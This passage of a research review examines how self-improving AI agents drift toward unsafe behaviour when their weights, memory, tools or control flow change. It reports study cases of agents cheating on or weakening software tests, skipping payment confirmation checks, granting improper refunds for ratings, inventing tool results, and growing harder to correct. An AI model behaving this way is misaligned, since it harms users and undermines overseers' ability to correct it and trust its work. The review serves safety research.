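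The guarantee requires many validation examples. Up to a constant factor, ε is the square root of (K + log(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of validation examples and δ the accepted chance of failure. With K = 100, δ = 5% and 10,000 examples, ε is about 10 points, so a change would have to improve the measured error by more than 20 points. With a million examples, the required improvement would fall to about 2 points. Hamm and Zhang had the same difficulty with their own guarantee, which allowed only one change in 18,000 simulated runs when they used 100 test items per category. Wang and colleagues accept that modern networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. They argue that this is less reassuring for an agent that can keep enlarging its class, since past success came from a learner of a particular size.

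*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the name Two-Gate for a different rule, which limits how far performance may change on tasks the agent already solves. Once an agent performs well enough, the remaining room for improvement is too small to outweigh the losses the rule must allow for, so no further changes can pass.

### Why separate caps may not be enough

The theory's main weakness for combined changes, which Wang and colleagues state themselves, is that their proofs take one axis at a time and hold the others fixed. If an agent changes several axes, the joint envelope is the one that matters, and separate caps are enough only if together they imply a cap on it. They add that individually harmless changes may interact to produce an unbounded envelope, and that nobody yet has a practical way to compute a cap that stays valid when changes combine.

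Bounding the VC dimension at each step is not enough either. A class with a single predictor has a VC dimension of zero, because it can't label even one point in both ways. An agent could move only through such classes, but if it could reach any predictor this way, the envelope would have an infinite VC dimension.

Counting workflows gives a feel for joint growth. Suppose an agent has n tools and carries out tasks in L steps, using any one tool at each step. It has n^L possible workflows:

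| | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tools | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 tools | 8,000 | 64,000,000 |

With 10 tools and 3 steps, an agent has 1,000 possible workflows. Doubling only the tools gives 8 times as many, and doubling only the steps gives 1,000 times as many. Adding the two increases to the original count predicts about a million workflows for the joint change, and multiplying the factors predicts 8 million. The true number is 64 million, so the changes compound on both the additive and multiplicative scales. Doubling the tools multiplies the count by 2^L, where L is the number of steps, and the second change raises L from 3 to 6. Limits of 20 tools and 6 steps imply a joint cap in this case, but testing each change separately would not have revealed its size.

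The same example shows how much learnability can differ from harmlessness. To label d points in every possible way, a class needs at least 2^d predictors. If each workflow counts as one fixed predictor, 1,000 workflows have a VC dimension of at most 9, and 64 million have one of at most 25. By this measure, the data needed for learning grows less than threefold, while the number of workflows that a safety tester might have to check grows by a factor of 64,000.

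An agent under a tight cap can also be harmful. An agent with only two policies, carrying out every request and refusing every request, has a VC dimension of 1. If its objective rewards completed tasks, it will quickly and reliably learn to carry out every request, including harmful ones. Spera's dangerous pair of capabilities would also fit under a small cap, since three capabilities make only eight possible sets. The theory supports using an agent's measured performance to predict how it will perform on new cases, but this helps with safety only if the performance measure includes safety.

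Keeping combined changes safe also depends on the gate, the rule that limits the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent might raise its utility by loosening this rule, so the rule has to be unchangeable, enforced from outside the agent or subject to a gate of its own.

### Changing weights and scaffold together to improve safety

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses updates to make agents safer, whereas the proposals above treat updates as something to defend against. The paper argues that a weak model may not follow sophisticated safety instructions, and that a model trained under a fixed scaffold gets no new guidance when new kinds of failure appear. The method therefore changes the agent's safety prompt, its bank of safety skills and its weights.

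A stronger model reads records of the agent's attempts and proposes an edit to the prompt or to the skills. The old and new versions then attempt the same tasks, and the edit stays only if the average reward rises and safety, ordinary usefulness and the quality of execution do not get worse. Under one skill, for example, the agent treats instructions in web pages and emails as information and keeps following the user's original request. In one run, five accepted edits increased the number of skills from 26 to 47. The researchers then trained the weights with the new skills available to the agent, first on examples of good behaviour and then by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward behaviour more likely.

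The experiments used two small models from the Qwen family. The AgentHarm benchmark contains harmful requests from users, and its harm score rises as the agent complies with more of them. AgentDojo contains ordinary tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. In the table, "scaffold" means the new skill bank. The weights-only agents had the same reinforcement-learning reward but the default scaffold. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

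| Model | Changed | Refusal rate | Harm score | Score on harmless tasks | Attack success, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Nothing | 29.0 | 56.5 | 83.1 | 2.4 |
| | Weights only | 25.1 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 1.8 |
| | Scaffold only | 77.0 | 16.8 | 77.5 | 0.9 |
| | Both | 83.8 | 12.3 | 71.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing | 7.4 | 35.0 | 43.6 | 13.4 |
| | Weights only | 2.3 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 9.8 |
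| | Scaffold only | 22.9 | 15.2 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| | Both | 71.9 | 15.5 | 63.4 | 2.4 |

Training the weights alone made both models more harmful. In Qwen3-4B the harm score rose by 22 points, but the score on harmless tasks also rose by about 20, so the agent may simply have become more competent. With the new skills in place, training brought the agent to the same score on harmless tasks while its harm score stayed near 15. The skills therefore made the training safer, and Spera's model cannot represent that kind of interaction.

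On the refusal rate, the interaction effect is 83.8 − 25.1 − 77.0 + 29.0 = 10.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and about 54 for Qwen3-4B. A positive value is good here. But some of the benefit may come from an extra round of training on good examples, which the agents with both changes had and the weights-only agents did not.

The advantage over scaffold changes alone is also uneven. For Qwen3-4B, adding the training hardly changed the harm score or the attack success rate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the harm score fell a little further, but so did the score on harmless tasks. AgentAlign, an existing safety training method, made Qwen3-4B refuse even more often, at 87.5%, but its score on harmless tasks fell sharply to 15.8. The best evidence for combining the changes comes from a benchmark that wasn't used to develop the agents. In that benchmark, an attack that hides a trigger in the agent's plan succeeded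 20% of the time against the original agent, 91% after training alone and 2.5% after both changes.

Combining safety improvements sometimes worked less well than using one alone. In Qwen3-4B with its original weights, the new prompt raised the refusal rate from 7.4% to 34.7%, the new skills raised it to 22.9%, and using both raised it to 29.0%. Mao and colleagues suggest that the combination can over-constrain the agent during long tasks.

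The researchers call their method "co-evolution", but the agents behind their main results changed in sequence. The skills evolved while the weights were frozen, and then the weights were trained while the skills were frozen. When the skills kept changing during training, the refusal rate fell from 83.8% to 63.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 71.9% to 6.3% for Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B agent then refused slightly less often than the original agent, and its harm score rose to 41.0, also worse than the original's.

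That result is also relevant to the case for gating. In the published procedure, each skill update must pass a test with the current weights, but the weight updates are not gated. The gate also compares each candidate only with the previous version. The procedure therefore has both of the gaps that can make a step-by-step check miss the total change, although the experiment does not show which gap, if either, caused the decline. Mao and colleagues conclude that reliable gains from such updates need "stronger global gates".

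The researchers also set the objective throughout. They wrote the reward, which counts safety in every task that contains an attack, and fixed rules compute it from the record of the agent's actions. The model that proposes edits has instructions not to change the tools, the task data, the scoring or the reward. Mao and colleagues want to keep evaluators outside the agent's control in future versions too. Their results are evidence that joint changes can improve safety when people choose safety as the goal and keep control of the scoring. An agent that pursued only task success would resemble the weights-only agents more closely, and might do worse.

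### Whether people can still correct the agent

An agent can pass all of these tests and still be getting harder to change. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a safe agent must also stay *teachable*. They mean that after any series of permitted self-modifications, it can still take in corrections, new rules and new goals, and apply them beyond the cases in which people supplied them.

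They describe three ways an agent could lose this ability. It may discard concepts that don't help its score, such as consent or deception, and then lack what it needs to learn from later feedback about them. It may change how it learns, giving steadily less weight to human correction while still learning from task rewards. Or its rule for approving changes may come to reject any change that would make the agent easier to correct. None of these requires the agent to be hostile. If corrections tend to lower its score, selecting for a higher score will tend to favor versions on which corrections have little effect.

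The evidence for this is thin so far. In a small simulation, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier for 2.4 times the planned amount, and its accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%. They then gave the normally trained and overtrained versions the same fixed dose of correction. On new examples, the normally trained version improved by 0.50 points and the overtrained one by 0.44, but the spread they report around each figure is several times larger than that difference. The classifier also did not modify itself; the researchers just extended its training. At most, the experiment illustrates how accuracy could stay level while correction becomes less effective.

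The argument is still a fair reply to SafeEvolve, whose benchmarks measure what the agent does after training, not how readily it would adopt a rule its developers add later. Wang and colleagues propose measuring this by giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections after each self-modification and checking how far its behaviour shifts on related cases. A gate could then reject any update that takes the agent below a set level, which they call a *learnability floor*. They concede that keeping an agent correctable may reduce its performance somewhat.

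Such a test is more complicated for an agent with several changeable parts, because people can correct it by editing its prompt, adding a memory or retraining its weights. Training might teach the model to ignore new instructions in its prompt while leaving it as easy to retrain as before, and a test that used only retraining would miss the loss. A learnability floor would therefore have to cover each kind of correction the operators expect to rely on, including the quick ones they would need in an emergency.

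## How much each kind of change weakens safety on its own

Showing that two changes compound requires knowing what each does alone. Shao and colleagues made the broadest set of such measurements (released in September 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference). They took existing self-improving agents, let each change one component, and tested its safety. They call harmful drift caused by self-improvement *misevolution*. The table gives their main results and the effects of the fixes they tried.

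| Component changed | Agent and model | Measure | Before | After | After a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | no fix tested |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusal of malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Agent modelled on Alita, eight models | Unsafe reuse of its own tools | not measured | 65.5% | no fix tested |
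| Control flow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusal of malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

### Weights

In Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues checked this training material and found nothing harmful, but all four models they tested still became less safe. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points. The losses were much larger on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malware. One coding model's refusal rate there fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, although its share of safe responses on HarmBench fell by only 7 points.

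To find out why harmless problems have this effect, the researchers trained the coding model to imitate its own correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a fall to 63.5% with reinforcement learning. They suspect that the pressure to get better at the task overwrites safety training that was already shallow. The comparison shows that the training method affects the size of the loss, but it is weaker evidence about the role of the data because both versions learned from harmless coding problems.

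SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. After training, it completed more unsafe actions, partly because it had become more capable. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. In one published example, the original agent clicked a text box on a phishing site and got stuck, while the trained agent clicked through. In another, the original agent refused to insert a horrifying picture into a video meant to frighten people, but the trained agent did it. An experiment that combines several kinds of self-modification would need to distinguish lost caution from added skill.

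Further training on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety restored 3.25 of the 4.5 points that the Absolute-Zero model had lost on HarmBench, but people had to supply the data.

One weakness of these experiments is that the Absolute-Zero models were not very safe at the start. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a replication with Qwen, Gemma and Llama models that initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. The replication used two training methods, one of them Absolute-Zero, and after 500 steps the models refused only about 70% to 75%.

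### Memory

The largest fall in the table comes from SE-Agent, whose weights never changed. It worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate on malware requests fell by 45 percentage points. Its attack success rate rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because about a quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks. Some of the effect may come from the prompt, which included an instruction to learn from earlier successes only in the runs with saved strategies.

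*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026) has a better control. A fixed set of routines stored from harmless tasks raised the attack success rate for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks, by 6 to 14 points on a test of browser agents, 3 to 12 in a simulated household and 2 to 7 on a second web test. The researchers then compared a memory that grows as the agent works with extra instructions of the same length. On the browser test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests with neither, 51% with the memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so the increase came from the content of the memories and not from the longer prompt.

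That content is mostly advice about getting things done. One household agent had stored a note recommending that it carry out tasks as a sequence of steps. When asked to open a cabinet and break a window, it cited the note and planned both actions. Human annotators examined cases like this, where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and usually attributed the change to such advice. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household setting, they attributed 39% of the cases mainly to memories that had corrected the format of the agent's answer, allowing a plan that would previously have failed to run. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

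One remedy is to store refusals as well. The researchers added 50 harmful tasks to the agent's experience and varied whether the memory recorded it complying, refusing or a mix of both. The attack success rate rose further when the memory recorded compliance. Recording refusals kept the rate down, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, a side effect known as *over-refusal*. Shao and colleagues tried a simpler fix. They told SE-Agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. Its refusal rate recovered 12.5 of the 45 points it had lost, and its score on 50 software problems did not fall.

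A memory of customer ratings can also mislead an agent. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent could see how well various actions had scored in the past. In a medical case, the records showed a 99% success rate for reassurance and 1% for a trip to the emergency room. With those records, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply. Across the models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe with such records, and none were unsafe without them. The "reference only" instruction lowered the average to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the skewed memories themselves, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would build one.

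In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had newer models write their own notes. During a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session with the note in view, it faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a large payment would go. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. For both models, a raw transcript of the same conversation led to fewer skipped checks than the notes in every comparison. The notes were worse partly because the agents had turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule.

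The same study contains the clearest failure to replicate. Agents spent ten sessions legitimately updating outdated software tests, and then faced tasks whose tests they could pass only by violating the specification. Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of these tasks without its notes and 74% with them. Sonnet 4.6 cheated only 4 points more often with notes, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, went from 18% to 19%. Fable 5 was still vulnerable to other memories. After conversations with users who had suffered from uncritical feedback, it found flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory. Liang and colleagues designed their high-stakes tasks to bring out harmful effects, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

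### Tools and skills

Shao and colleagues gave each agent 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent wrote a tool in response to a harmless request. In the second, reusing that tool could be dangerous. For example, one agent wrote a function that unpacks archives without checking the file paths inside them, so unpacking a malicious archive could write files outside the intended folder. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, 34.5% with a flawed tool and 31.0% with a sound tool that the agent used without the necessary checks.

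This failure rate is high, but self-modification may not be the cause. The researchers did not measure how often the same models handle the second task unsafely when they write new code for it. They proposed scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to package the projects as tools. The best of six models refused in 7.3% of cases. The researchers had prompted the agents to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference, which probably made the malicious code harder to notice. When they told the same model to refuse unsafe projects, its refusal rate rose to 69.0%.

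*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let a personal assistant rewrite only its instructions, only its memory procedures, or only its tools and skills, and compared each version with a copy that could not change. An automated search looked for tasks on which the changed agent failed and the unchanged copy stayed safe. In the cases it selected, agents that had changed their tools and skills failed 55.8% of the safety tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

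The unchanged copies failed none of these 720 tests, but the search had selected tests for that result. Over all 3,435 attempts, including those the search discarded, the changed agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. This smaller gap is a better guide to the average effect, although it also comes from tasks that a search wrote to provoke failures. The components also have no fixed ranking. Among the selected tests, memory changes led to failure 70% of the time with the model Kimi K2.5 and 19% with Grok 4.3.

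Two other studies looked only at skills. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills. After completing unsafe tasks, all 21 saved unsafe procedures as skills, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session on a harmless task. A fix cut this later harm by 16 points with little loss of usefulness. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that harmless skills can have a similar effect. When agents repeated the tasks from 151 violation-free runs with skills available, 50 of the repeat runs contained a safety violation. That count leaves out any runs that became safer, so it is not a net increase. In nearly half of the newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a safety rule without achieving the harmful goal, so an attack success rate would not have counted them.

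### Control flow

AFlow searches for a better program around a fixed model. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on short programming problems, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The winning program, which had the model write three answers and then choose one, looked harmless. But with it, the model refused only 5.6% of malware requests, and its attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

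The researchers traced the problem to the step that chooses an answer. In one case, the request was for a program that takes orders from a remote server and sends spam. Two of the three answers only printed a message that they had contacted the server, while the third did connect to it. The model chose the third because it was more detailed and matched the description best.

Having three attempts may also lower the refusal rate by itself. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the model always chose an answer over a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, which is 4.8% of the time (0.363³). That is close to the measured 5.6%. But attempts at the same request tend to be similar, so this probably explains only part of the fall.

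Telling the model to avoid unsafe answers at this step raised the refusal rate to 13.1%, still far below its original level. People added this instruction after they had found the dangerous step, and they could not easily have predicted which step the search would add.

### Slow decay and sudden failure

Shao and colleagues argue that changes to weights and changes to memory weaken safety in different ways. They tested Absolute-Zero every 10 steps during 200 steps of training, and its safety gradually declined. In a simulated customer-service job, the safety of an agent that learned from customers' ratings held roughly steady until round 60 of 100, then collapsed. Its logs recorded that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

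The evidence for this contrast is thin. The researchers smoothed the training curves, which makes any decline look more gradual. They tested the service agent on only 10 questions at a time, so four changed answers would appear as a 40-point drop. The simulated customers may also have encouraged misconduct. Under the only scoring instructions printed for these simulations, which were written for a sales job, the agent gets high marks only if it lies about the product.

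Later results fit the contrast only in part. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, models that lost about 25 points of refusal over 500 training steps had lost 15 to 20 of them within the first 200. Memory can also weaken safety slowly. In the longest run in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, the attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps. But sometimes a single experience is enough to weaken it. After one session of legitimate test repair, Sonnet 4.6 weakened 52% of the correct tests that it should have left alone, up from 11% without memory.

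A more dependable difference is that one training step usually changes the weights only slightly, while one note can take full effect on the next task. The timing of a memory failure can therefore depend on a single event, and a change to another component can make that event more likely. Suppose a service agent's safety collapses the first time it grants an unreasonable refund and gets a good rating, and that this has a 1% chance of happening in each round. The chance of a collapse within 50 rounds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If self-training raises the 1% to 3%, a test of the training without the memory would show a difference of only 2 percentage points, but the chance of a collapse within 50 rounds would rise to 78%. By round 500, both agents would almost certainly have collapsed. Researchers studying combined changes could therefore find a large interaction or none, depending on when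 they tested the agents.

### Why the separate losses cannot be added up

Shao and colleagues' formula allows components to change together, but each of their main experiments changes only one kind of component. The experiments also use different agents and mostly different models and tests, so the sum of the losses in their table would not describe any actual agent. Das and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately and left combinations for future work.

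The appendices of the misevolution study contain no run in which one agent changes two of its own components. The closest is a small test of memory and tools, in which the researchers gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool, made the tools fail, and counted how often the agents invented a result. Adding memories of past plans raised the rate from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 60.0% to 70.0% for GPT-4.1, a difference of three tasks for each model. Shao and colleagues call this initial evidence that risks interact. But they broke the tools themselves and ran no version with working tools, so they lack two of the four rates needed to measure an interaction effect.

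Another appendix reports separate tests of memory and control flow using the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the same malware requests. Memory lowered the refusal rate from 46.3% to 11.9%, and the new control flow lowered it from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model was more vulnerable to changes in control flow. The new control flow did eliminate a larger share of refusals (85%, compared with 74% for memory) and raise attack success more (29 points, compared with 22), but memory lowered the refusal rate by more percentage points (34, compared with 31).

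These two losses add up to 65 points, more than the model's starting refusal rate in either test. If the losses multiplied, the model would refuse about 2% of the requests, or roughly 3 out of 160. Testing both changes together from this starting point would therefore produce hardly any refusals under either prediction, so it could not show whether the changes compound. That test would have to start with a model that refuses nearly everything, as Qwen3-Coder-480B did before it had any memories.

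## Whether changes to weights and scaffold add up in performance

In 2026 several groups published systems that improve a model's weights and its scaffold in one loop, and some compared this with changing only one of the two. These comparisons are the clearest evidence so far on whether the effects of two kinds of self-modification add up, though nearly all of them measure task performance.

### How alternating training works

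Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Harness*, describe a typical procedure. Their agent solves competition mathematics problems and can write and run Python code. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts a set of problems with its current weights and scaffold.
2. A second language model, the critic, reads the failed attempts and assigns each one a cause. The cause may lie in the scaffold, such as an ambiguous prompt or a faulty tool definition. If the model itself made the mistake, the critic leaves that failure alone.
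3. The critic proposes small edits to the scaffold while the weights stay fixed. An edit stays only if it reduces the failure it targets and does not lower performance on a separate set of problems. The system makes five passes of diagnosis and editing.
4. The agent runs again with the improved scaffold, and the system keeps the successful runs.
5. The model trains on those runs while the scaffold stays fixed. The new pair starts the next round.

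In this loop, a repaired tool leads to successful runs that the model can train on, and the better-trained model gets far enough in its tasks to expose subtler faults in the scaffold. This is also a case of carryover, because the scaffold edit affects the weights through the runs it made possible.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues alternate between optimising the weights and the scaffold because optimising both at once is impractical. Testing a scaffold requires complete runs, success or failure at the end of a run gives little information, and a change to the weights can alter which scaffold edits make sense. Kim and colleagues add that simultaneous changes make it hard to assign credit. If new weights and a new prompt are introduced together and the score rises by five points, nobody can tell whether the prompt helped or did harm that the training outweighed.

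*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) updates the scaffold and the weights in the same round instead of alternating between them. It computes each update independently from the same records. The system keeps runs from the last four rounds, although different scaffolds produced them, and trains the model towards the runs that scored best on each task. It can use these older runs because it evaluates each one with the prompts and tools that the model had at the time, whereas MetaClaw discards old records when its skills change.

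### Experiments with all four agents

In *VACE*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen3.5-9B to test all four agents needed to measure an interaction effect. They tested the agents on OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, and AutomationBench, a set of workplace tasks in human resources, marketing and finance. They set one allowance for training and another for scaffold proposals. Each single-change agent used one allowance, and the joint agent used both.

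Kim and colleagues tested three of the four agents on 60 competition mathematics problems, using the smaller Qwen3.5-2B model. Their results tables omit the original agent, but its score must have been 0%, because none of its test answers was in the form the scoring program accepts. The weights-only agent could train for up to six passes through the problems, and the scaffold-only agent had 60 rounds of search. The joint agent could do nearly as much training as the first and nearly as much search as the second.

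| Benchmark | Neither | Scaffold only | Weights only | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 32.11 | 35.28 | 38.83 | 45.26 | +3.26 |
| AutomationBench | 50.26 | 61.62 | 66.10 | 75.19 | −2.27 |
| Competition mathematics | 0 | 0.42 | 15.42 | 24.79 | +8.95 |

Mathematics is the clearest case of compounding. The scaffold search alone achieved almost nothing, scoring 0.42%, or two correct answers in 480 attempts. The small model wrote so much that about 96% of its responses hit the length limit, and no instruction or limit in the scaffold could fix this. A little training shortened the responses, and scaffold edits then began to work. In the joint run, the first search raised the share of answers in the accepted form by 3.5 points, while a search ten times as long with the original weights raised it by 0.6 points. Kim and colleagues report each run's best score on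 the test problems, which inflates the results for every agent in the comparison.

The two interaction effects from VACE are small and have opposite signs on both the additive and ratio scales. On OfficeQA, 3.26 points is between three and four of the 109 test questions. Qi and colleagues trained one agent per condition and tested it three times, so they measured how much a score varies between tests but not between training runs. Their results are compatible with effects that add up.

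The formula also fits these experiments imperfectly, because it assumes that the joint agent contains the same two changes as the single-change agents. The joint agent's scaffold evolved around changing weights, so it differs from the scaffold of the agent that changed only its scaffold. The table therefore measures the interaction between two *methods* of improvement. To measure the interaction between two particular changes, researchers would have to test the joint agent's final weights in the original scaffold and its final scaffold with the original weights. Qi and colleagues suggest cross-tests of this kind as a further step.

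### Experiments with an agent missing

On LawBench, an agent reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and picks the correct charge from 191 options. *SIA* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 13.5% at first, 50.0% after scaffold changes alone and 70.1% after scaffold changes and training. The training began only after the scaffold had stopped improving, and the paper gives no matched budget for the two stages. *SIA* doesn't include an agent trained with the original scaffold, so the interaction effect can't be computed. *Co-Harness* and *HarnessX* also lack this comparison.

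| Benchmark | Neither | Scaffold only | Both | Gain from scaffold only to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench (%) | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 | 20.1 |
| Graphics-chip code (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.355 |
| Cleaning gene-expression data (0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.048 |
| Three mathematics contests (%) | 54.2 | 58.5 | 78.9 | 20.4 |
| GAIA (%) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 4.3 |
| WebShop (%) | 36.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 5.0 |

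The first three rows come from *SIA*, the fourth from *Co-Harness* and the last two from *HarnessX*. The last column shows how to read each row. On LawBench, training added 20.1 points once the new scaffold was in place. The two changes compound if training would have added less than that to the original agent, and partly duplicate each other if it would have added more.

The 70.1% figure might also overstate how well the model would do on new cases, because during training on LawBench it was rewarded for how well the classification scripts it wrote did on the test cases. The gene-expression result is also weaker evidence for training than it looks. The whole gain came from two lines of code that round the data to whole numbers and remove negative values. A scaffold edit could have contributed those lines, though *SIA* presents weight updates as supplying knowledge that no scaffold edit could.

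The *Co-Harness* figures are averages over two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, after two rounds. "Neither" is an agent with a human-written scaffold. The scaffold-only agent went through the editing stage once, while the joint agent also had later edits, so training does not account for all of the 20.4 points. Chen, Xiao and colleagues call their gains "compounding", meaning that scores kept rising from round to round, by 15.0 points and then 5.4, but training alone could produce the same pattern.

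The *HarnessX* comparison used Qwen3.5-9B on 103 GAIA questions, which require research with tools, and 100 WebShop online shopping tasks. The system had up to 15 rounds, with five training steps in each. The table gives results from the best round. In the final round, the joint agent led by 3.4 points on GAIA and 4.0 on WebShop, or about four tasks on each. The researchers scored the agents on the same tasks they had used to improve them.

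*JoMoHa* (2026) trains both the model that does the task and the model that writes its scaffold. The joint system scored 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for weights only and 80.5% for scaffold only. Little can be inferred about interaction from scores this high. If the original agent scored below 70%, adding the two separate gains to its score would give more than 100%, so the interaction effect would have to be negative.

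*Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains weights, but only those of the model that edits the scaffold, while the model that does the tasks stays fixed. On a set of coding problems, the resulting scaffold reached 82.1%, against 62.6% for the best rival method. Training can therefore produce a better editor, but the experiment does not test whether gains from scaffold changes add to gains from weight changes in the model that does the tasks.

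### The schedule can change the sign

Qi and colleagues applied other schedules to their two benchmarks, with the same methods of training and scaffold editing. One followed *SIA* and finished the scaffold before any training. Another alternated like the system of Kim and colleagues, but without VACE's final gate, which accepts a scaffold edit only if it raises the score with the newly trained weights. Each schedule gives its own interaction effect:

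| Schedule | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold first, then training | −1.3 | −12.1 |
| Alternating without the gate | −1.3 | −9.2 |
| Alternating with the gate | +3.3 | −2.3 |

On AutomationBench, finishing the scaffold before training gave 65.35%, slightly less than training alone. Each figure comes from a single trained agent, so the exact values are not very reliable.

The mathematics experiment gave a similar result. When Kim and colleagues completed all the training before starting the scaffold search, the joint agent scored 15.63%, and the interaction effect was −0.2 points. The effect was +9.0 points with alternating phases and +12.5 with a schedule that used shorter training phases. They attribute the difference to long phases fitting one component too closely to a version of the other that is about to change. The long scaffold search kept raising the score on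 its own practice problems but barely improved the test score. Very short phases can also fail. In one run with only two rounds of search at a time, the search selected a scaffold that had scored well by luck, the model adapted to it, and the run became unstable.

The gate's records show that 17 of 44 scaffold proposals lowered the validation score when paired with the current weights. The system had written them in response to real failures, but those failures came from runs made during training, some of which used earlier weights. One edit to the OfficeQA agent would have cut its score from 60.4% to 49.1%. Some of the smaller drops may be noise, since the validation sets had only 53 and 58 tasks.

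### When training breaks the fit

The largest interaction effect in these studies is negative. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) first evolved a scaffold for Qwen3-Coder-30B on seven business tasks, including payroll audits and stock alerts. Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did even better in the same scaffold, so they trained Qwen to imitate Gemini's successful runs. Qwen's success rate then fell on all seven tasks, by 4 to 30 points. The same training recipe had helped in the original scaffold.

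| | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| After imitation training | 35.5% | 63.1% |

The interaction effect is 63.1 − 78.0 − 35.5 + 29.2 = −21.2 points. Its sign does not depend on the choice of scale, because training raised the success rate in one scaffold and lowered it in the other. It is unclear whether the two trained agents had the same weights. If the researchers trained a separate model for each scaffold, the table compares two uses of one training recipe rather than the effect of one weight change in two scaffolds.

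Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to planning. The evolved scaffold suited the weaker model's habit of working step by step, and imitation replaced that habit with the expert's style, which the weaker model could not carry out to the end. In one payroll audit, the scaffold told the agent to compute the result, check it once and finish. The original model did this in 14 to 20 steps. The trained model also wrote the correct output, but then opened it 29 times and had still not submitted it after 78 steps.

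The broader evidence for this explanation is mixed. A language model sorted the failed runs by cause, and planning errors rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of failures in the evolved scaffold. Multiplying such shares by the average failure rates gives rough numbers of failures per 100 runs:

| | Planning failures | Failures from missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, before and after training | 1 → 7 | 43 → 35 |
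| Evolved scaffold, before and after training | 0 → 5 | 10 → 16 |

Imitation damaged planning about equally in both scaffolds. The scaffolds differed more in knowledge, where training helped in the original scaffold and seems to have hurt in the evolved one. Planning errors account for only about a third of the 15 extra failures per 100 runs in the evolved scaffold, unless the sorting missed some planning errors. The loss of fit is well established, but its cause is less certain.

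The same effect appeared with Google's Gemma 4. On the website-management task, the evolved scaffold raised the model's success rate from 46.7% to 55.6%, and imitation then lowered it to 41.1%.

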